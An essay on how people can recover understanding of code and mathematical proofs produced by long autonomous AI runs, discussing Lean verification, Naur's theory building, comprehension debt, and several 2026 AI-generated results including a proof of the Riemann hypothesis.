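# Recovering Human Understanding of Work Done in Long Autonomous AI Research Runs

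## Knowing that something works and knowing why

AI agents now write software, prove theorems and run experiments with little human involvement, and they often produce more than anyone has time to read. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, such as running code and editing files, towards a goal a person gave it. An autonomous run is a stretch of hours or days in which agents work without a person approving each step. A run leaves artifacts such as code, proofs, logs, datasets and reports. There is usually some evidence that the work is right, but much less often a person who knows why. Recovering human understanding means building that knowledge afterwards.

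In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks a team of agents to rewrite its billing program. Three days later the agents deliver 150,000 lines of code that pass all of several thousand tests. Six months later the tax rules change, and an engineer who wrote none of the code has to change how it rounds. That same week, an auditor has to sign a statement that the bills are right. A new agent can read the files for them, but it starts with only the information in them. Mathematicians have faced the same situation on a larger scale. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code, which a public process certified before anyone had written out the argument for readers.

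The engineer and the auditor need answers to three questions that are easy to confuse. Is the work correct, meaning it does what its stated goal requires? Why does it work? Is it safe to rely on or alter, including for purposes nobody wrote down? Answering one can leave the others unanswered, as even a very small program shows.

### A sorting program that sorts nothing

A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Passing it shows only that the code gives the expected answer for that input. A specification is a precise statement of what a program or proof should achieve. A proof that a program meets its specification is a much stronger guarantee because it covers every input, but it guarantees only the properties included in the specification.

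Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output list y be in order, meaning that yᵢ ≤ yⱼ for any two positions i < j. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification on every input. The proof is short and valid: an empty list has no two positions to compare.

The missing clause needs to say that every value occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input. For a list of numbers, only one output then satisfies the specification. Weaker clauses allow wrong outputs. If the specification adds only that the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If it adds only that the same values must appear, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even with both additions, it can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3.

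Even so, different methods can meet the same specification. Merge sort splits the list in two, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first remaining items. It works because each half is already in order, so the smaller of the two front items is the smallest of everything left. Insertion sort, which slides each item into place among the ones before it, also meets the specification. On a shuffled list of a million items, merge sort needs roughly 20 million comparisons and insertion sort roughly 250 billion.

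Suppose the items are customers, sorted by surname. When two surnames tie, merge sort normally takes the customer from the left half first, because the code tests for "less than or equal". An engineer tidying up changes this to "less than". The output is still in order and still contains every customer the right number of times, so the code still sorts correctly. But customers who share a surname now come out in reverse order, which breaks any other program that relied on their earlier order, for example by date of purchase. Only someone who knew why the comparison allowed equality could have seen that the change was unsafe.

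### What a proof checker settles

Much of the strongest evidence for agents' work now comes from Lean, a programming language in which people and agents can write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid, and Lean's reference manual describes it as doing nothing except check proofs. Other programs, called tactics, search for the steps of a proof. They can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A bug in a tactic may waste time, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

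The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof, given everything the file imports. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes any step the author left blank. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel. For high-risk cases, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a program called comparator replays the submitted proof and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and the stricter checks are meant for both.

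Even with the strictest checks, a reader has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the comparator and the isolated environment it runs in, and has to trust that no human made a mistake in the statement. The kernel would, for example, correctly accept the proof about the sorting program that returns an empty list, because the proof does establish the flawed statement as written. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a proof about a program requires trust only in the kernel, but anyone who expects the compiled program to behave accordingly is also trusting the compiler.

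Checking an argument can teach people something about why it works. Fukui, a psychiatrist and an outsider to mathematics, had submitted a paper claiming that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer who suspected a hidden error, but had not looked for it, advised putting the proof into Lean. One step would not go through. The manuscript had shown that a certain expression was not a square as a polynomial, and had treated this as proof that the expression could never take a square value. The second claim does not follow from the first, since t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial but equals 1, a square, at t = 0. To continue in Lean, Fukui had to write the missing claim down as a separate assumption, and then had to find where the sixty-page manuscript had assumed it without proof, because Lean did not locate the mistake.

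Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, goes further in his slides *Lean*, calling a formal proof a map that readers can navigate by clicking through to any definition and tracing any dependency. The slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao on updating a formal proof after a later paper improved a constant from 12 to 11. The work starts with changing the number in the main theorem, and Lean then rejects whichever steps no longer follow. This helps anyone who has to alter a proof, but Tao and Fukui both already knew the argument when they came to Lean. A reader who starts from an agent's proof does not, and the cases that follow bear on how much the map helps such a reader.

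### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers took up the problem almost fifty years ago over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to calculations on 1,834 configurations and having a computer check each one (Cook, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, 2026). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their later description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, 400 pages on microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

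In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the four-colour argument was a proof at all. Tymoczko held that a proof must be convincing, must be formalisable, and must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it for themselves. The four-colour argument was not surveyable, and Tymoczko described it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment. If so, mathematicians believed the theorem partly in the way physicists believe a measurement.

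Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Many proofs that students can't follow are still accepted as proofs. Arguments that involve a machine can also be readable. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) notes that people can survey some formal proofs, and that some proof languages were designed to be legible. By contrast, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites a 2016 result whose proof takes up almost 200 terabytes and has been verified by a program but never read by a person.

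Tymoczko's objection was both that the computation might be wrong and that nobody could see why the theorem holds. The first worry has mostly gone. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour proof that the small kernel of Coq, an older proof assistant, could check from end to end, so readers no longer have to trust a large amount of special-purpose code. The second worry remains. Cook observes that everyone accepts the theorem, but there is still no proof that shows a human reader why four colours suffice.

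### What mathematicians want from a proof

The topologist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. People knew the theorem was true and also wanted to understand it. Thurston compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want a table of answers. On this view, mathematicians prove theorems in order to produce human understanding.

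Thurston's best evidence comes from his own early career. He proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry, and published the most important of them. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the way he had written up the work, in a formidable style that recorded conclusions and assumed background few readers had. He also thought other people saw too little left in the field for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he thought, and sent the notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars formed around the notes, though readers still wrote back that a single section had taken them three weeks.

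Thurston was describing his own life, and he had a stake in the account. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that later writers often forget he was answering a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had held up his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from their concerns, which were honest labelling of what authors have proved and a reliable written record. A proof checker now supplies much of the reliability they wanted, but it does not help with the foliations problem, where the theorems were true, the papers were in print, and the author was alive and willing to explain.

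### The theory in the builders' heads

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which having a theory of an activity means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

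The central example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that would have wrecked the design and that ignored what the existing structure could already do. The documentation discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

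Naur concluded that programmers who have the theory can do three things that documentation cannot do for them. They can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, explain why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly to a demand for change because they see how it resembles what the program already does. Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. He held that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and advised throwing away the old program text and solving the problem again.

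If that is right, an agent's program is dead from the start, since no human team ever had its theory. But the evidence for such a strong claim is thin. It consists of two cases from Naur's own experience or that of colleagues, and a philosophical argument that no set of rules can capture the similarities programmers perceive. Naur also warns that reviving a program takes a lot of effort and may produce a theory that differs from the original, which implies that a new team can arrive at some theory of an old program. Code written by agents may have no original human theory to match, so a theory that fits the code and supports sound changes would be enough. Naur's other advice, to start again, is much easier to follow now that agents can write the replacement, but no human team would have a theory of the replacement either.

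### Comprehension debt

Engineers have recently started calling the condition of Naur's group B "comprehension debt", meaning the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. The narrower definition is more useful because every team depends on libraries that none of its members has read and that they mostly don't need to read.

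Technical debt, an older term, refers to shortcuts in the code itself. Programmers usually take these shortcuts knowingly, have a fair idea where they are, and notice them through slow builds and tangled dependencies. Comprehension debt is the team's lack of understanding of its code. The code may be clean and pass all its tests, so nothing slows the team down until someone has to make a change. Either debt can exist without the other, since a programmer may know a messy program well and an agent can deliver a clean one that nobody understands. Osmani retells a case from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, whose student team found in its seventh week that it could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The main problem, more than messy code, was that no one on the team could explain why it had made its design decisions or how the parts should fit together.

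More tests and fuller specifications help, up to a point. People don't write tests for failures they haven't thought of, and when an agent changes a program's behaviour and updates hundreds of tests to match, the team cannot tell from passing tests whether those updates were right. Osmani argues that a specification detailed enough to settle every choice is more or less the program itself. Researchers have begun to measure how well people understand code that AI wrote for them, but any measurement needs a standard for what counts as understanding.

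A person has recovered an understanding of a piece of work if they can explain it, predict how it will behave, and modify it correctly, a list close to Naur's three abilities. Explanation is the weakest evidence by itself, because people can repeat an agent's summary without being able to use it. Prediction is harder to fake. Before running a program that sorts customers by surname, an engineer should be able to say which of two customers with the same surname will come first. Modification requires the most understanding. For example, the engineer might have to make the program sort from Z to A while still keeping tied customers in their original order. Someone who understands a proof should similarly be able to say what each assumption is for, predict where the argument fails if one is removed, and adapt the method to a related problem.

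## OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred new mathematical results, and mathematicians then had to work out why they were true. Konstantin Kakaes counted 377 results in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A month later, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and long-standing advocate of Lean, counted 722 papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. By then a sign error had led OpenAI to retract three papers, none of which included Lean code.

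People did little of the work that produced the results. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release, out of roughly 4,000 the model had attempted. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Fourteen papers needed repairs within the first four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

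OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, readers had a paper and sometimes Lean code. They also had no individual author to ask, because every paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard thinks a reader should settle four questions before concluding that the paper's theorem is correct, even when Lean's kernel has accepted a proof and especially if AI wrote the code.

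The Lean statement may not match the one in the paper. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code compiles and looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as written. Anyone who knows Lean would notice this quickly. Other statements are much harder to read because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean definitions that human experts have checked, does not yet contain the objects they mention. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

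The classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is an even harder case. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the statement means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would make the list wrong and therefore impossible to prove. A proof doesn't offer this reassurance when a mistake makes the statement easier to prove, as with the sorting program that returns an empty list.

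Checking whether the code compiles catches unfinished code, code that no longer works with the current version of Lean, and code that no outsider has managed to run. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the code, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for it until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it did compile. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem, because otherwise it can succeed without checking the proof.

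Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. The author may have left a step blank, added an axiom that assumes the hard part, or imported a file that changes what a word in the statement means. Buzzard therefore asks separately whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Comparator, the program that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement, can do much of this work.

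Finally, the code may exploit a bug in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. It had no blank steps, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced this to a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old copy of an independent checker because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), so a reader can check a proof with several kernels using one command.

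A small audit suggests that, of the four questions, the one most likely to reveal errors is whether the English description matches the formal statement, which a kernel cannot check. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write the website Artificial Wasteland asked all four questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files prove. The agents were checking their own site, and the files are far simpler than OpenAI's.

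### Code that leaves out the main theorem

OpenAI's release has the same gap. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38, or 13%, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. His example is Paper 194, in which OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is that a ring's multiplicity, a number that measures how badly behaved the ring is at a point, cannot go down when the ring is extended in a certain well-behaved way. The paper covers every case, with no restriction on dimension or the kind of numbers involved, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but someone reading the paper and the code side by side could easily think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

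Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorems, and guesses that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. He also has no reason to expect the other papers to fail his tests. As of mid-November, many of them had not yet been tested. Another mathematician, posting as theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

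Even when a Lean file states the right theorem, its proof may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's earlier proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. An AI can change the argument to get a proof accepted by Lean, which has no access to the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, and a specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean file. Until someone does, readers of the paper may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

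Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes Lean-verified claims, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points will try to picture three crossings, fail, and see why there can't be three. Lean checks a proof mechanically, so nobody gains this understanding from the check. Friedman says mathematicians build intuition through many such failed attempts at refutation, and experienced ones can then spot in one conversation which assumptions a problem needs.

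### A synthesis of known ideas

Mathematicians did acquire something like that picture for the most celebrated result in the release. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of this region. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since these zeros are symmetric about 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either.

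A zero with real part β adds a fluctuation of roughly x^β to the number of primes below x, so the proof limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, the limit is about 10²¹, or some 5% of the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below x. The full Riemann hypothesis, which an AI proof settled in November, lowers the limit to about 10¹².

The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room to rig it. The argument introduces a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted factors. The paper presents its main contribution as a way to make two existing comparison methods work together.

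By 19 October, thirteen days after the release, number theorists had worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine. It needed no new concepts, though they had long expected that any such proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered. Both were studying the proof, and they had a strong reason to, since Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. Kakaes writes that mathematicians were only starting to get answers about what the proof could mean.

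### Simpler proofs within days

On 26 October OpenAI released three more results and tried a different procedure. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups of people to understand the manuscripts. One of the results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of the theory of hard computational problems had relied.

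The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the puzzle requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it, and the task is to determine whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ choices. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, because every algorithm needs time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. Researchers then used this assumption to show that many other problems are hard, including finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to one another.

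Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2 to the power of a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n). The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c, which refutes the hypothesis.

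The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The constant pushes any speedup to far larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the paper's choices of parameters and found that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. OpenAI's paper does not give this threshold. Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found it correct, for a slightly weaker bound. Someone deciding whether to rely on the algorithm needs Szeider's threshold much more than the theorem, since no computer could store an input large enough for the new method to take effect. Finding the threshold also required understanding the algorithm well enough to predict how it would behave.

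Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, two days after the announcement. Fortnow praises them for aiming at simplicity rather than the best bound, and recommends O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wants to understand the proof. They could simplify it because refuting the hypothesis requires only that the exponent divided by n tends to zero, no matter how slowly. An expositor can therefore replace a complicated step with a simpler one that gives a weaker bound, as long as the ratio still tends to zero, but has to know which steps can be weakened this way. Bernardo Subercaseaux also noticed a new consequence of the result, a faster way for ordinary computation to simulate machines that are allowed to guess. The simpler proofs and the new consequence go well beyond repeating the argument, and would count as modification under the standard of explaining, predicting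 and modifying.

The simplification continued through November. Less than four weeks after the announcement, the physicist and blogger Siggy (2026) outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a different, simpler proof that used only elementary methods.

Anthropic had refuted the hypothesis independently and posted its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on 27 October on Hexagon, a new preprint server. Hexagon requires contributors to disclose how well they understand what they post, as Kakaes explains in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and Anthropic's paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". O'Donnell's exposition was online by 28 October, so people outside both companies were writing the explanation while at least one of the companies was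 still working to understand its own result.

### Credit for earlier work

Another of the 26 October results concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, often by replacing continuous space and time with a fine grid. To prove that the theory exists, mathematicians must show that the grid results converge to a consistent theory as the grid becomes infinitely fine. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of this for four dimensions, which solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

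OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand this result as well. Such a group has to work out which parts of the proof are new and which come from earlier human work, and this is much easier when the paper gives proper credit. In September, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had angered mathematicians, partly because of concerns about how the company had obtained it and who deserved credit for the ideas (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*).

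Missing credit is unfair to the people who had the ideas, and it makes a proof harder to understand. In a long technical argument, most steps are standard and a few contain the new idea. Readers usually tell them apart by the citations, and without citations they have to study every step as if it might be the important one. An earlier paper often explains the method in a simpler setting, with examples and a discussion of where it fails, which readers need to adapt the method to another problem. A citation also identifies people who may be able to explain the method. Dunn and Radziwiłł could help explain the quasi-Riemann proof partly because they recognised their own techniques in it. If nobody names the source of a technique, the person best able to explain it may never learn that it was useful.

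The company's signature adds to the problem. David Holmes, a mathematician whom Kakaes interviewed for Quanta Magazine, points out that an author has traditionally had the idea, written the text, taken responsibility for mistakes and been able to answer further questions. An AI model cannot fill all of these roles. When Kakaes asked why one OpenAI paper had no names on it, a spokesperson said it was the work of everyone at the company. That may be true, but confused readers still have no specific person to contact.

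### What made a result quick to absorb

How hard a paper is to understand seems to depend less on its length than on how much of the material its readers already know. Specialists understood the main ideas of the 199-page quasi-Riemann paper within two weeks, and much of it was already familiar to them. The release also contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. A reader who wants to know why it holds has to absorb those papers too.

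A written paper and plenty of expert attention are not enough to make a proof understandable either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September had both, along with a Lean proof and a large prize. Specialists also had their own approach to the problem. Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Tristan Buckmaster had announced progress on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Yet more than a month after OpenAI's result, Avigad and colleagues still described the written proof as mostly incomprehensible. They say the same of most of the papers in the October release.

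The most likely explanation is that people absorb a proof quickly when they can shorten it. Number theorists could treat large parts of the quasi-Riemann argument as things they already knew, and complexity theorists could drop the parts of the Exponential Time proof that only improved the bound. Both ways of shortening a proof depend on the reader as much as on the text. Naur's programmers had the same advantage when they saw at once how a proposed change resembled something their compiler could already do.

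These few cases are all famous, though. Experts chose to read the papers because their results have important consequences, so it is hard to separate the effect of familiar ideas from the effect of the experts' effort. Most of the 722 papers will never get a shepherd or thirteen days of attention from the people whose techniques they use. The quality of the paper matters much more in those cases, and nobody has measured how long a competent reader needs to read and understand one.

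### The dispute over hasty formalization

AI's success at writing Lean has led some enthusiasts to call for formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad and colleagues, seven mathematicians with long experience of formalization, share the goal and expect AI to do much of the work, but object to the haste. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards, such as generalizing the theorem, connecting it to other fields or finding better definitions.

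Avigad and colleagues' best evidence comes from sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. A team was already formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results on the problem in Lean when the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof with AI in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the company's code, found that this was not worth the effort, and discarded it. The team then continued its own version, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting use for Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof.

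They also argue that poor formalization does lasting damage and is worse than none. Libraries that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars, and a rushed project could discourage good research and disrupt the habits that research depends on. They fear that a large failure could set the field back decades and make recovery difficult or even impossible. The sphere-packing case supports the claim about waste, because the people with the most use for the code couldn't use it. It is weaker support for the claim about lasting damage. The sphere-packing team and Buzzard both continued their careful versions after the quick ones appeared, but both had started before the AI proofs existed. A young mathematician or a funder choosing a new project might well decide that a theorem with a Lean proof needs no more work.

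The argument for speed is stronger when a theorem is new. With a Lean proof, experts know that a 199-page paper is probably worth their time before they start reading, and Avigad and colleagues accept that it played this role for Navier–Stokes. Some mathematicians also care about certainty for its own sake. Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres led to a major formalization project, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Quick release also lets other people start explaining a result. If OpenAI had held back the Exponential Time result until it had written a good exposition, O'Donnell could not have simplified it in October, and other researchers would have gone on proving theorems from a false assumption.

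Another, less attractive motive for speed is to claim priority. Fortnow observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification was not finished. Under this practice, publication waits for verification but not for a readable explanation, so whoever claims a theorem first has less reason to ever explain it.

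OpenAI's conduct changed somewhat over the month. With the first release, it promised better citations and exposition and said it would fund workshops on major results. Three weeks later it brought in the shepherds. Avigad and colleagues also name two earlier AI results that they think the companies handled well. One is OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points in the plane, and the other is Anthropic's work on the density of the zeta function's zeros. Other mathematicians later built on both results.

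On this evidence, releasing a new theorem as soon as Lean accepts it is easier to defend than mass-producing formal proofs of old ones. Researchers needed to know about the Exponential Time result immediately because it changed what they could assume, whereas they already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true.

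## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. OpenAI's October results had come with papers, but Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the code was seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file had any comments.

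The note describes the mathematics in fragments. Maier (2026) summarises it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*: the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, and the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which had settled a simpler version of the problem. On the day the proof appeared, nobody could explain it from start to finish, including Alpöge, who announced it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. In his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that McBurnett (2026) highlights in *After the heroes*.

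Much of the press coverage added that a written version would fill 250,000 pages. In the note, Alpöge gave this figure as the length of a text he had decided not to post, but three days later he called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had made the text as long as possible because he couldn't make it readable anyway, and that its real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still 300 times as long as OpenAI's paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

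### What the checks settled in a day

Mathematicians started checking the code within hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and Lean's kernel had replayed them all by about 18:17. Nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the exported proof at 19:05 after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof of soundness. It accepted the proof in just over three minutes and confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

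The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had produced the same raw proof file. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks from the original archive and found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

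A few slow checks were still running on 22 November, and some older checkers could not read the file because they did not support one of its constructions. No checker rejected the proof, and the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true was settled.

A person still has to read the statement. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the site's AI agents count 24 lines to read, including the list of axioms, and remove the statement's clauses one at a time to see what goes wrong. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the theorem would be false without the clause that excludes those zeros. Another clause excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's zeta function happens to equal −0.977 at 1. If its construction had produced 0 instead, the statement would have been false without this clause,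 for a reason that has nothing to do with primes.

Alpöge's files also prove the same kind of result for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that control how primes divide among remainders, such as the primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Those statements come from the release itself, not from Mathlib, so they need more careful checking. They cover zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made the theorem false, because one of these L-functions is ζ(s) multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, and that factor is zero at s = 2πik/log 2 for every whole number k, where the real part is 0.

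A reader only has to read 24 lines and trust several kernels to be certain that the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is true. But the reader learns nothing from this about why the zeros lie where they do. McBurnett quotes Buzzard telling a reporter four days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### A ceiling on a sum over primes

With so many uncommented files, even finding the hard part of the proof took work. Bartosz Naskręcki's map of the argument, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides it into 14 components and links 107 statements to specific places in the Lean code. Broadly, the proof has three steps. It establishes an upper bound on a certain sum over primes, shows that this bound rules out zeros with real part above 1/2, and then uses a symmetry to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part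 below 1/2.

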